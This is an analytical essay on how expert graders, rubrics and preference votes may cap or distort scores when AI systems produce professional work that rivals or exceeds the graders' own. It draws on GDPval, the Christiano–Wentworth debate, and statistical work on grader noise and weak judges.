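# Expert graders as the ceiling on open-ended evaluations of professional work

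## How experts grade professional work and how a score can hit a limit

To find out how well an AI system does professional work, researchers give it a task from some occupation. The finished work, or deliverable, might be a report, a spreadsheet, a slide deck, a drawing or a legal memo. Most such tasks have no answer key, so researchers hire expert graders, people with experience in the occupation, and ask them how good the deliverable is or which of two they prefer.

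Expert grading raises few worries while the graders know the job better than the model does, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, tested seven AI models on tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals rated nearly half of the best model's deliverables at least as good as a fellow professional's. If models keep improving past that point, graders will have to recognize work that is better than their own. They may be able to do so, or scores may stop rising, or even fall, while the work keeps getting better.

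### Why a legal memo or a floor plan has no answer key

In *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal writing, Nagl (2026) calls an answer open-text when the candidate writes free prose and no key could cover every acceptable answer. Two candidates may reach opposite results on the same facts and both deserve good marks. German examination law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Grades therefore depend on judgment, which varies between examiners. In one study that Nagl reports, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, using a model solution but no point scheme. On the 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by almost six and a half points on average.

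A floor plan is similar. Software can check that every bedroom meets the minimum area and that a wheelchair fits through the corridor. But two good plans for the same plot can have completely different layouts, and an architect has to judge whether morning light in the kitchen is worth the lost storage.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) defends expert grading by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice in it, with feedback. A property lawyer meets these conditions for ordinary leases. But she has had no practice with memos better than any she has read, and no feedback on them, so the argument gives much less reason to trust her judgment of those memos.

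### One lease memo, graded three ways

In an invented task, a bakery with four years left on its lease asks whether it can leave next spring. An AI model writes a two-page memo of advice. A practising lawyer has also written a memo, which serves as the reference deliverable.

In a blind pairwise comparison, a second property lawyer reads both memos without knowing who wrote which, and decides which is better or calls a tie. The model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins over many tasks, and it depends on how ties are counted. If the model wins 45 comparisons in a hundred, ties 10 and loses 45, its win rate is 45% if only wins count and 55% if ties count as wins.

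A rubric is a list of criteria that an expert writes before anyone reads the model's memo. Here it might give four points for finding the break clause (the term that lets a tenant leave early), three for noticing that the bakery must give six months' notice, two for warning that unpaid rent could void the break, and one for a sensible next step. Graders then mark the memo item by item. Real rubrics vary considerably. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of law and finance questions, experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, which allows deductions. *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of expert-level science, uses ten-point rubrics for its open-ended questions and counts seven points as a success.

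Preference votes do without both the reference memo and the list. The bakery's owner types the question into a website, a preference arena, gets anonymous answers from two models and picks one. The site's operators turn many such votes into a ranking, often with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every model a rating R and, on the usual Elo scale, puts the chance that model i beats model j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400)).

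A lead of 200 points then means winning about 76% of the votes.

### Four ways a score can stop tracking quality

Suppose four successive models each answer a hundred lease questions of this kind, and we know which answers are truly better, which nobody running a real evaluation could know. Model 1 beats the lawyer's memo on 40 questions and Model 2 beats it on 75. Models 3 and 4 both beat it on all 100, and Model 4 also beats Model 3 on all 100. The table shows the win rates, in percent, that graders would produce under each limit, assuming no ties.

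| Limit at work | Model 1 v. lawyer | Model 2 v. lawyer | Model 3 v. lawyer | Model 4 v. lawyer | Model 4 v. Model 3 | Model 4 v. Model 3, majority of nine graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline limit alone | 40 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise limit (one verdict in five wrong) | 44 | 65 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 98 |
| Recognition limit (just below Model 3) | 40 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
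| Familiarity penalty (on 60 of Model 4's memos) | 40 | 75 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The baseline limit is the top of the scale. A model reaches it when its work always matches or beats the reference, or meets every criterion. Models 3 and 4 both score 100 against the lawyer, though graders prefer Model 4 in every side-by-side comparison. Under the rubric, both would get ten out of ten. Model 4 would earn nothing extra for pointing out that the landlord's failure to repair the roof gave the bakery another way out of the lease, because the rubric has no criterion for it.

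The noise limit is the highest score a model can expect when graders make random errors, even if the model is better on every task. Graders skim, tire and misread clauses. If a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability e, and the model is truly better on a share q of tasks, its expected win rate is q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e. For a model that is better on every task, q is 1 and the expected win rate is 1 − e, or 80% if one verdict in five is wrong. *FrontierScience* uses the term "noise ceiling" and expects a lower one for its rubric-graded questions than for those with a checkable answer.

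Nobody can observe e directly, but it can be estimated roughly from how often graders agree. Two graders who err independently agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time, which would put e near 18% and the noise limit near 82%. These figures are rough, partly because Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie against a win as half an agreement. They also found more agreement on weaker models, whose deliverables are easier to tell from a professional's. So as the gap in quality widens, graders probably make fewer errors and the limit rises.

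Grading errors can cap scores much lower when a rubric is strict. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, describes a legal test with a median of 55 criteria per task, where the main score gives no credit unless a deliverable passes every one. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly failing each criterion, a flawless memo graded on 55 criteria would pass about 58% of the time.

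Both limits can hold down scores even when graders recognize quality perfectly well. The baseline limit is arithmetic, and a stronger reference lifts it. The noise limit comes from slips unrelated to the quality of the work, and more graders lift it. With nine graders voting by majority, Model 4 would come out ahead on 98% of questions. Nagl cites a real example from 1968, when 17 US law professors graded the same essays. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean no random error, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96.

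Adding graders doesn't raise the recognition limit, the level of quality above which graders no longer see differences. In the table, Model 4 wins only half its contests with Model 3, and a panel of nine does no better than one grader because all nine are guessing. In a preference arena, models above the limit would have nearly equal ratings at the top. If the limit were exactly at the professional's own level, every better memo would look only as good as the lawyer's, and the win rate would stall near 50%, with ties counted as half. A win rate well above 50% is therefore evidence that the limit is higher, unless the graders are rewarding something other than quality, such as layout.

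The familiarity penalty is a lower grade for correct work because the grader is unfamiliar with its approach. Suppose that on 60 of the hundred questions Model 4 takes an approach few lawyers would, such as advising the bakery to sell its lease to a competitor, and graders mark those memos down as eccentric. The best model then scores the same as the worst. A rubric can also build in the penalty by listing only the steps of the expected approach. *JADE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rubrics are too rigid for the many valid ways to do a professional task. German law treats the penalty as a reviewable error, and according to Nagl, courts check in full whether an examiner has marked a defensible answer wrong.

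### Manheim's chess argument and the "no upper limit" claim

David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines someone in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs and asks grandmasters to mark their moves. This would have worked for decades, because the grandmasters would have caught the blunders and their marks would have put the programs in roughly the right order. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, because grandmasters' moves were no longer always the winning ones. Ten years later, every engine was better than the best humans, and human marks would have been meaningless. In reality, the programs' rankings came from games they played against each other.

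Most professions have no such match to settle which of two pieces of work is better. Manheim, whose examples come mostly from medicine, separates two cases. If a system finds a cancer that no radiologist can see on the scan, its score against the radiologists' labels drops, but the tumour eventually becomes apparent and somebody could go back and check, though he doubts that anyone would. If a system recommends a treatment that doctors believe is harmful but that would work better, the doctors reject it, so the patient never gets the treatment and there is no outcome to show that the doctors were wrong.

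Manheim's essay makes two predictions that would look different in the data. A grandmaster who cannot tell a slightly better engine from a vastly better one has hit the recognition limit, so the score levels off. A doctor who rejects the better treatment is applying a familiarity penalty, which lowers the score. The essay is a thought experiment, with no record of grandmasters actually marking engine moves. The chess analogy also has a weakness, because a legal memo, unlike a chess move, comes with its reasons written out, and a reader who could never have found the argument may still be able to check it.

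Patwardhan and colleagues list "No 'upper limit'" among GDPval's advantages. Their main measure is a win rate, currently against a professional's deliverable, and they point out that they could keep evaluating by replacing that deliverable with work from increasingly strong models. They kept the claim in the later conference version of the paper, where graders rank deliverables by how well each fulfils the request.

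Replacing the reference does remove the baseline limit. The table's first row shows that with Model 3 in the lawyer's place, Model 4 wins every time, as it should. But the same professionals still compare the memos. The other rows show that once the model and its new reference are both too good for these graders to tell apart, the win rate stays at 50% for every later model. The graders' limit remains unless they can recognize quality at any level, and changing the reference gives no reason to think they can.

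Artificial Analysis has already replaced the reference in its version of the test by comparing models only with one another and giving them Bradley–Terry ratings. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* leaderboard in late 2026, ratings ran from 1866 in first place to 1730 in fifteenth, with margins of roughly 20 to 25 points either way, so the scale still separates models. But the company also replaced the expert graders with three AI models. One of them, Claude Opus 5, is in fifteenth place, so it judges fourteen entries rated above it, and Manheim's worry applies to it as much as to a grandmaster.

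### Checks that do not depend on the graders

Suppose a real evaluation gives Model 3 and Model 4 the same score. Either the graders have reached their recognition limit or Model 4 is no better, and asking the same graders again won't show which. A lower score for Model 4 is just as ambiguous, since it may really be worse. High agreement among the graders doesn't help, because graders with the same training can miss the same things. To tell these cases apart, a study needs to include work above the graders' level and check quality in a way that doesn't depend on them.

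A few tasks have outcomes that can be used to check the graders, such as the result of a chess position or, in some professional work, a later event like whether the bakery gets out of its lease. For other tasks, researchers have to build the check in. JudgmentBench, which Nagl describes, prompted for legal answers at three levels of quality and then asked attorneys to grade them. The attorneys' pairwise verdicts closely matched the intended order, with a correlation of 0.91, while their rubric scores barely matched it, at 0.15. Without the intended order, nobody could have known which format had gone wrong. However, the design fixes only the order of the levels, so the top level may be no better than what the attorneys could have written themselves.

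Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for contradictions in a model's answers instead of judging whether each answer is correct. They found that a chess engine assigned opposite values to equivalent boards. By the same logic, a model that gives the bakery opposite advice when only the bakery's name changes has made a mistake, and a lawyer doesn't need to locate the mistake to establish this. Passing the test doesn't show that a model is right, since it can be consistently wrong. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) goes further by bounding, without the true labels, the probability that a model outperforms the average human annotator. But the method is for classification, where every answer comes from a fixed set of labels, and not for open-ended work such as a memo.

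"Sandwiching" is probably the closest imitation of the real problem. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) describes it as a way to study the oversight of stronger systems. Researchers choose a model whose ability lies between that of its graders and that of domain experts. For instance, law students could grade the lease memos, and experienced property lawyers could provide an independent check. This shows directly how well people judge work above their own level. Applying the result to experts means assuming that the gap between them and a better-than-expert model is like the gap between the students and the lawyers, and nobody would be available to provide an independent check in that case.

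## What argument and mathematics say about judging work better than one's own

### Whether evaluating is easier than producing

People who expect experts to be able to grade work that is better than their own often start from the idea that judging something takes less skill than making it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, calls this a very general principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Its best-known defender is Paul Christiano, who argued about it online with another researcher, John Wentworth. They disagreed about whether people could hand safety research to AI systems and still tell good results from bad, which is close to a grader's problem.

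Applied to graders, Christiano's argument has four steps:

1. To produce good work, a person has to find it among a vast number of possible memos, designs or proofs. To judge it, a person only has to examine the one in front of them.
2. In some fields this makes judging far cheaper than producing.
3. Ordinary professional work resembles those fields closely enough.
4. So an expert can recognize at least some work that they could not have produced.

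Factoring a number can be far harder than checking the factors. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, gives the example of someone who multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks you to recover them. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Anyone who can multiply can do it, so a grader's skill at factoring doesn't limit which answers they can judge. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some NP problems can't be solved quickly.

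For ordinary work, Christiano argued from experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a fraction of the effort it took to commit, and that recognizing a useful program is easier than writing it.

Wentworth objected that NP is a biased sample because it contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it cannot show that checking is easy elsewhere. His counterexample was the task of writing a computer program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

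Christiano replied that a customer can refuse the awkward cases. A customer who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that barely exceeds six inches can ask for a taller pile. If she asks for a program that stops and can't tell whether this one does, she can send it back. This protects a customer but doesn't help a grader much, because of the familiarity penalty. A grader who marks down whatever she can't check will mark down sound work along with unsound work.

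In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, Wentworth writes that he believes most of the things in his house, from the keyboard to the refrigerator, have faults he would have paid to avoid but didn't notice because he didn't know what to look for. For instance, a desk and screen can hold the neck at a bad angle, and the ache comes hours later with no obvious cause. Some properties of a desk are easy to check, but in his view they rarely include everything that matters to the buyer.

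A lawyer grading lease memos is in a similar position. She can check that a memo gives the right notice period, but she is unlikely to notice that it lacks an argument she has never thought of. A blind pairwise comparison helps because the better memo may contain that argument, which lets her see what the other lacks. Christiano made the same point about software when he argued that finding a security flaw in code is extremely hard, but verifying a correct claim that the flaw exists is usually easy. Graders should therefore do best when the better work's advantage is explicit in the text, and worse when it is a wisely chosen omission or a better sense of which risks matter.

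Several readers replied to Wentworth that his examples don't refute Christiano's slogan that evaluating is *easier than* producing, because they show only that evaluating isn't *easy*. A person who overlooks a chair's faults is still better at testing chairs than at building them.

The readers are right about the slogan, but graders need a stronger claim. Suppose that work of quality 100 takes ability 100 to produce and only 80 to judge, and that the same ratio holds at every level. An expert with ability 100 could then judge work up to quality 125. That limit is above the expert's own level, but a model could still pass it. The limit would disappear only if the ability needed to judge work stopped rising as the work improved, as it does in factoring.

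How far above their own level experts can judge work probably depends on the field. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant argued that robust evaluation is easy only in fields that share certain foundations, which AI safety research does not yet have. A speaker in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* found that evaluation varies in difficulty even within that research. Professional work varies too. A spreadsheet's arithmetic is easy to check, like factoring, while advice on whether to sue is harder to judge, more like Wentworth's desk. Neither Wentworth nor Christiano measured anything, and a proper test would require investigating many different goods and tasks in depth.

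### Collins and Evans on judging upward

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between judging experts by technical understanding of their subject and judging them by social understanding, which considers their manner, consistency and reputation. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the book, reports that they consider social understanding "omni-directional", because people can use it to judge experts above or below them, and technical understanding "down-directional", because it works on experts below them. Collins and Evans call a specialist's judgment of a lesser expert "downward discrimination".

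Experts would judge technical work better when its author knows less than they do. A senior property lawyer reading a trainee's memo knows what the trainee knows and has seen most of the possible mistakes before. When she reads a memo by someone who knows more than she does, an unfamiliar step may be an insight or a blunder, and she lacks the knowledge to tell which.

Experts often fill that gap with social cues. *Expertise revisited II*, a later revision of the scheme, uses the term "domain specific discrimination" for the non-technical knowledge by which specialists judge their peers. Collins saw this among physicists searching for gravitational waves. When one team failed to find what another had reported, the team that reported it could always blame careless work, so physicists relied on reputation, skill and institutional setting to decide whom to believe.

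A blind comparison removes most of these cues, for good reason, because graders might otherwise reward a famous name or mark down a machine's work. But graders must then rely mainly on technical understanding, which on this account is least reliable when the work is better than their own.

The scheme does have a category, "technical connoisseurship", for people who judge work they couldn't produce. It comes from experience of judging rather than doing, as when an architect who has never laid a tile recommends tiles to a client. Similarly, a lawyer who writes average memos may have read hundreds of excellent ones and know how they differ from her own, though her experience extends only as far as the best memo she has read.

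None of this gives an error rate. According to American Scientist (2008), the book's account of expertise relies on Collins's long research into controversies in gravitational-wave physics, and it deals with judging experts and their claims, not with grading anonymous documents side by side.

### How much error a given level of agreement implies

GDPval's 71% agreement put the error rate e near 18% and the noise limit near 82%. For any agreement A of at least one half, the same reasoning gives

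e = (1 − √(2A − 1)) / 2.

If three graders with GDPval's error rate vote on each task, the majority is right with probability

(1 − e)³ + 3e(1 − e)²,

or about 92%, and with five graders the figure is about 96%. The extra votes are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average, so three verdicts on each of their 220 published tasks would need more than 660 hours for a single model.

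The calculation leaves out ties and assumes that graders are equally likely to err on every task. The second assumption makes the answer too optimistic. Suppose instead that graders are always right on 42% of tasks and guess at random on the other 58%. They agree on all of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, which again comes to 71%. But their average error is 29%, so a model that is better on every task wins only 71% of the time. A majority vote of three graders does no better than one grader, because the vote is still random on the hard tasks. If graders are right at least half the time on every task, 71% agreement is consistent with any noise limit between 71% and 82%.

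Noise also depends on what graders have to decide. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave pass or fail verdicts on separate factual, quantitative and structural requirements. Pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time, which puts e near 0.1%. Lawyers would probably agree almost as often on whether a memo states the notice period. Such agreement wouldn't show that they agree on which memo is better, or that the requirements cover everything that makes a memo better.

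### Why a larger panel can repeat the same mistake

Voting helps only when each grader is more likely to be right than wrong, a condition that comes from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority voting. Suppose the better memo takes an approach that graders tend to distrust, so that each has a 40% chance of recognizing it as better. A majority vote of nine graders is then right only about 27% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 2%. The theorem also implies that a judge who is right only slightly more often than wrong can produce a sound ranking over enough cases, which may help explain how weaker chess programs have ranked stronger players.

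The rate at which graders agree doesn't show whether they are right more or less than half the time. Two independent graders who are each right with probability 0.4 agree 52% of the time, and so do two who are each right with probability 0.6. GDPval's 71% agreement would fit graders who were wrong on 82% of tasks as well as graders who were right on 82%. The first possibility is implausible for professionals comparing ordinary work, but it is harder to rule out when the work is better than any they have seen.

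The change in agreement between graders as models improve is more informative than any single agreement rate. When a model is much worse than a professional, nearly all graders prefer the professional's deliverable, so they agree. Agreement should fall as the model catches up. If graders can recognize superior work, agreement should rise again once the model is better than the professional, because most will prefer the model's deliverable. The table shows the expected agreement for invented win rates, assuming that the chance of preferring the model is the same on every task. Each cell gives the win rate and then the agreement, in percent.

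| What graders do | Model well below the professional | Model level with the professional | Model well above the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize better work | 10, 82 | 50, 50 | 90, 82 |
| See no differences above the professional's level | 10, 82 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Penalize an unfamiliar approach | 10, 82 | 50, 50 | 20, 68 |

GDPval found higher agreement on weak models, which fits all three rows, so researchers can distinguish the rows only by testing models well above the professional. They would also need to consider the win rate alongside agreement, because agreement also rises again under a familiarity penalty, but in that case the model loses.

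The test can mislead in two ways. If graders all like polished formatting, their agreement and the win rate would both rise as models got better at formatting, even if the advice hadn't improved. A model that is plainly better on half the tasks and plainly worse on the rest also has a win rate of 50%, but graders would agree almost perfectly. Comparing successive models on the same tasks would help with the second problem but not the first.

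### Certifying a judge when nobody has the answers

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, by Qiongkai Xu, Christian Walder and Chenchen Xu, gives a way to show that a model labels items more accurately than the average person, even when nobody can see the true labels. Several people and the model label the same items. The method uses agreement between the labels to put an upper bound on the average person's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. The model is more accurate if its lower bound is above the average person's upper bound.

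The upper bound follows from the fact that two people agree at least whenever both are right. If they were right independently, this would happen with a probability equal to the product of their accuracies. The method assumes that one person's being right never makes another less likely to be right, so the true probability is at least that product. Averaging over all pairs gives

average human accuracy ≤ √(mean agreement).

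For graders who agree 71% of the time, the bound is about 84%. This is close to the 82% from the noise calculation, but it doesn't require independent errors. The exact bound is looser because its mean includes each person's perfect agreement with themselves. Xu, Walder and Xu also use a tighter, approximate version that leaves those pairs out, and the 84% comes from that version.

For the lower bound, they compare the model's labels with the combined human labels, such as a majority vote. Some matches occur because both labels are right and others because both are wrong in the same way. The method assumes that when the human label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. The accidental matches are then no more common than the cases in which the model alone is right, so

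model accuracy ≥ agreement between the model and the combined human labels.

To test both assumptions on problems with known answers, Xu, Walder and Xu asked ten online workers which color or shape was most common in each of 100 images. On shapes, the average worker was right 54% of the time overall, and 59% of the time on images that another worker got right. The two vision models the researchers trained also met the second assumption. But the method could miss a real advantage, because its bounds did not clearly separate the workers from a model that was slightly better than them at colors.

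Researchers have used the method to certify real systems. The task in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human accuracy was at most 90.4%, and a model called SemBERT agreed with the combined human labels 91.9% of the time. With 10,000 test items, the confidence that SemBERT beat the average annotator was 99.99%. On a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the best model's margin was also about one point, but there were only 1,821 items and the confidence was 62%.

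A grader's verdict that one lease memo is better than another is a label, but the memo itself is not. The method could therefore certify a judge, human or automated, as better than the average expert grader, but it could not certify the author of a deliverable.

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated judge that agreed with expert graders 66% of the time, but it would have to exceed 84% to pass. Even a perfect judge would fail with only one expert verdict per task, because it would match that expert only about 82% of the time. Against a majority of three independent experts, a perfect judge would score about 92% and pass. But with 220 tasks the paper's formula would give a confidence of only about 31%, and reaching about 98% would take around a thousand tasks.

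The assumption about the model is hardest to defend for an automated judge trained on expert verdicts, since it may have learned the experts' mistakes too. Suppose experts share a view on every task, that view is wrong on 30% of tasks, and each expert departs from it at random 18% of the time. A judge that reproduced the shared view exactly would match the majority of three experts on about 92% of tasks, and the method would put its accuracy at least that high. Its true accuracy would be 70%, because it would be wrong wherever the shared view was wrong. It would still beat the average expert, at 63%, because it would not make their random errors. Xu, Walder and Xu cite a real case from 1970 in which a model trained to mimic experts' predictions outperformed the experts.

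They advise collecting a small set of true labels to check the assumptions wherever possible, but nobody could supply those labels for memos better than any expert's.

### How little a weaker judge can save

Another way to use an imperfect judge is to let it grade thousands of deliverables and correct its errors with a small sample of trustworthy verdicts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) asked how much this can reduce the number of trustworthy verdicts needed.

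A judge whose errors go uncorrected can rank models exactly backward. Suppose she answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models against her own answers. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. She marks those 5 wrong but marks A's 15 mistakes right, because she made them too. A therefore scores 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, and scores 85. A perfect model scores 80. Among models that are right wherever the judge is right, every improvement lowers the score.

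Real models don't fit this condition exactly, but the damage can still be large. Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten of the best models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which Llama itself had 79% accuracy. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled, though not fully reversed.

The backward ranking depends on the judge marking by her own answers. A lawyer does this if she decides for herself that the bakery can't leave and then fails any memo that disagrees. Christiano's claim about evaluating matters when she instead reads the memo's argument and changes her mind.

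Correcting the judge requires some deliverables that both the judge and a trusted expert have graded. The estimate is the judge's average score on the large set, plus the average difference between the expert's score and the judge's on the small set. This removes the bias, however bad the judge is. But a poor judge leaves the difference hard to estimate, so the small set has to stay large. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true scores, the saving in expert verdicts is at most a factor of

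1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task, ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most halve the number of expert verdicts needed. An evaluation that needs 200 expert verdicts without the judge would still need at least 100 with it, even if the judge graded a million deliverables. The limit applies to every method that is unbiased without knowing in advance how the judge errs, provided the expert verdicts are a random sample.

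The reason is clearest with a very good model. Suppose it succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge is right 90% of the time, on successes and failures alike. The judge flags 9 of the 10 real failures and 9 of the 90 successes. Half of its flags are false, so they are a poor measure of how often the model really fails. Here the formula allows a factor of about 1.6, so 61 expert verdicts would give as precise an estimate as 100 would without the judge.

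In experiments with real models, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above a factor of two only when a judge was stronger than the model it graded, and usually much stronger. They also found that a judge can agree with the truth 85% of the time and still inflate or depress a model's score by 15 points. Without further assumptions, such a judge can reliably rank two models only if their scores are more than 30 points apart, and the best models usually differ by a few points at most.

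The theorem assumes that judging a task is about as hard as doing it. When judging is easier, a model judge can replace more expert verdicts. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, it can reduce the number of expert verdicts needed by up to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many mistakes, by up to a factor of twenty. The question on which Christiano and Wentworth disagree therefore affects how many expert verdicts an evaluation needs.

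Dorner and colleagues wrote about automated judges, but they point out that the mathematics also applies to people, such as poorly instructed crowdworkers. It applies to professionals too, once the models they grade are better than they are. The professionals' verdicts would then be the cheap, biased ones, and a more reliable source would have to correct them. Under the theorem, using the professionals' verdicts could reduce the number of more reliable verdicts needed by at most half, but the theorem doesn't identify a source for those.

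*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. These are how often the judge passes good work and how often it passes bad work, and they can differ between kinds of output. A law firm could estimate both from past cases for ordinary lease memos. For memos better than any lawyer's, however, the first rate is how often the judge recognizes superior work, which the evaluation would still need to find out.

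## Blind comparisons with professionals' own work

### How a GDPval task becomes a score

To build GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total earnings among those done mainly on a computer. That gave 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, industrial engineers and real estate brokers. They then recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished deliverable.

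*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of these tasks, in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to quote a price to a possible client. The model gets the request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and produces an Excel file. The professional's own Excel file is the reference deliverable.

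Another professional from the same occupation reads the request, opens both files without knowing where either came from, ranks them and writes down the reasons. This takes over an hour on average. Graders seeing a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, roughly a quarter of the 404 minutes that professionals took on average to do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues also give a longer average of nine and a half hours for doing the work, but a few tasks of up to 100 hours raise that figure, and half the tasks take five hours or less. The shorter grading time fits Christiano's claim that judging is easier than doing the work, though it doesn't show that the verdicts were right.

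For the main results, each model attempted all 220 published tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, which would take one person about a year of full-time work.

### Scores up to February 2026

In the 2025 results, graders rated 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly. On Patwardhan and colleagues' win rate, which excludes ties, GPT-4o scored 12.5% and the much newer GPT-5 scored 39.0%.

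By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham. The ordinary GPT-5.2, at its highest effort setting, scored 71% (50% wins and 21% ties). The gap between the two models is three points if ties count as wins and ten points if they don't. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because, on some tasks, the professional's work may leave little room for improvement. If the professional's quote already has the right prices and meets the standards, a perfect model can only tie. But Epoch AI, the research group that published their comparison, plots only wins by default on its page about the benchmark.

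Scores had not levelled off by then, since the best one had risen by 26 points within months. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5.2, so 74% shouldn't be read as a ceiling.

GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of the comparisons and lost 26%. This suggests that graders can recognize when advice is better than a professional's, unless they were rewarding better presentation instead.

The limit set by grading noise is a more immediate concern. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 67%, with ties counted as half. If graders still agreed as often as they had in 2025, the highest score any model could expect was between 71% and 82%. If the maximum was 82%, GPT-5.2 Pro was truly better on about 77% of tasks, and if it was 71%, the model was already within four points of it. Random grading errors would therefore be enough to explain a later plateau around 80%.

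Some of the model's advantage may also come from hindsight. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One task calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, as if that period were still to come. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, which the professional could not.

### What made deliverables lose

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the graders' written reasons for four of the models. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost most often because they did not follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often failed to provide promised files, ignored the reference data, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting.

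A grader doesn't need to be better at the job than the model to notice a missing file. Most of these losses were therefore easy to judge, and they are weak evidence of how the same graders would judge work better than their own.

A further experiment shows that presentation can affect win rates. The researchers gave GPT-5 a long prompt with instructions to convert its documents to images before submitting them and look for cut-off text, overlapping graphics and similar defects. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt also included instructions to check the work against the request, so the gain didn't all come from appearance, but it added no knowledge of nursing or real estate. Some of the later rise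 to 74% could also have come without any increase in professional knowledge.

### Second opinions and agreement between graders

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts to rate a sample of the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 29% of ratings, the experts judged the work bad or catastrophic, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work to the professional's.

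Random error could account for the reversal of nearly a quarter of GPT-5's losses, so these reversals don't show that graders overlooked superior work that often. Suppose that each grader independently gets 18% of comparisons wrong and that, ignoring ties, GPT-5 lost 61% of the time. A second grader should then overturn about 24% of its losses and 38% of its wins. Because there are fewer wins, the two kinds of reversal would cancel out, and re-grading everything would leave the score unchanged.

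The second experts also knew that the model had lost, which may have made them reluctant to disagree. Re-grading by people with the same training as the first experts also would not reveal a familiarity penalty that both groups share.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is the average value of

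1 − |H₁ − H₂|.

The overall average was 70.8%, the source of the 71% in the noise calculation.

Chance explains part of the fall in agreement as models approached the professionals' level. Two graders who voted at random, choosing GPT-4o 12.5% of the time, would agree on 78% of tasks because both would usually choose the professional. If they chose a model half the time, they would agree on only 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, less suitable for scores that include ties. But weighted kappa handles ordered scores, and it would have shown how much of the fall came from harder judgments.

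GPT-5.2 Pro may have been good enough to test whether agreement rises again once a model is better than the professional, but the published 70.8% covers the seven models of 2025. Brand and Burnham point out that the number of people who judged each deliverable isn't stated for later evaluations. Without that number, the higher scores can't be tested the same way.

The blinding was also incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged, and they acknowledge that graders may have been able to guess the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs would have been another clue. A grader who recognized the model's deliverable would know that the other was the professional's, and could have favored either one.

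### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

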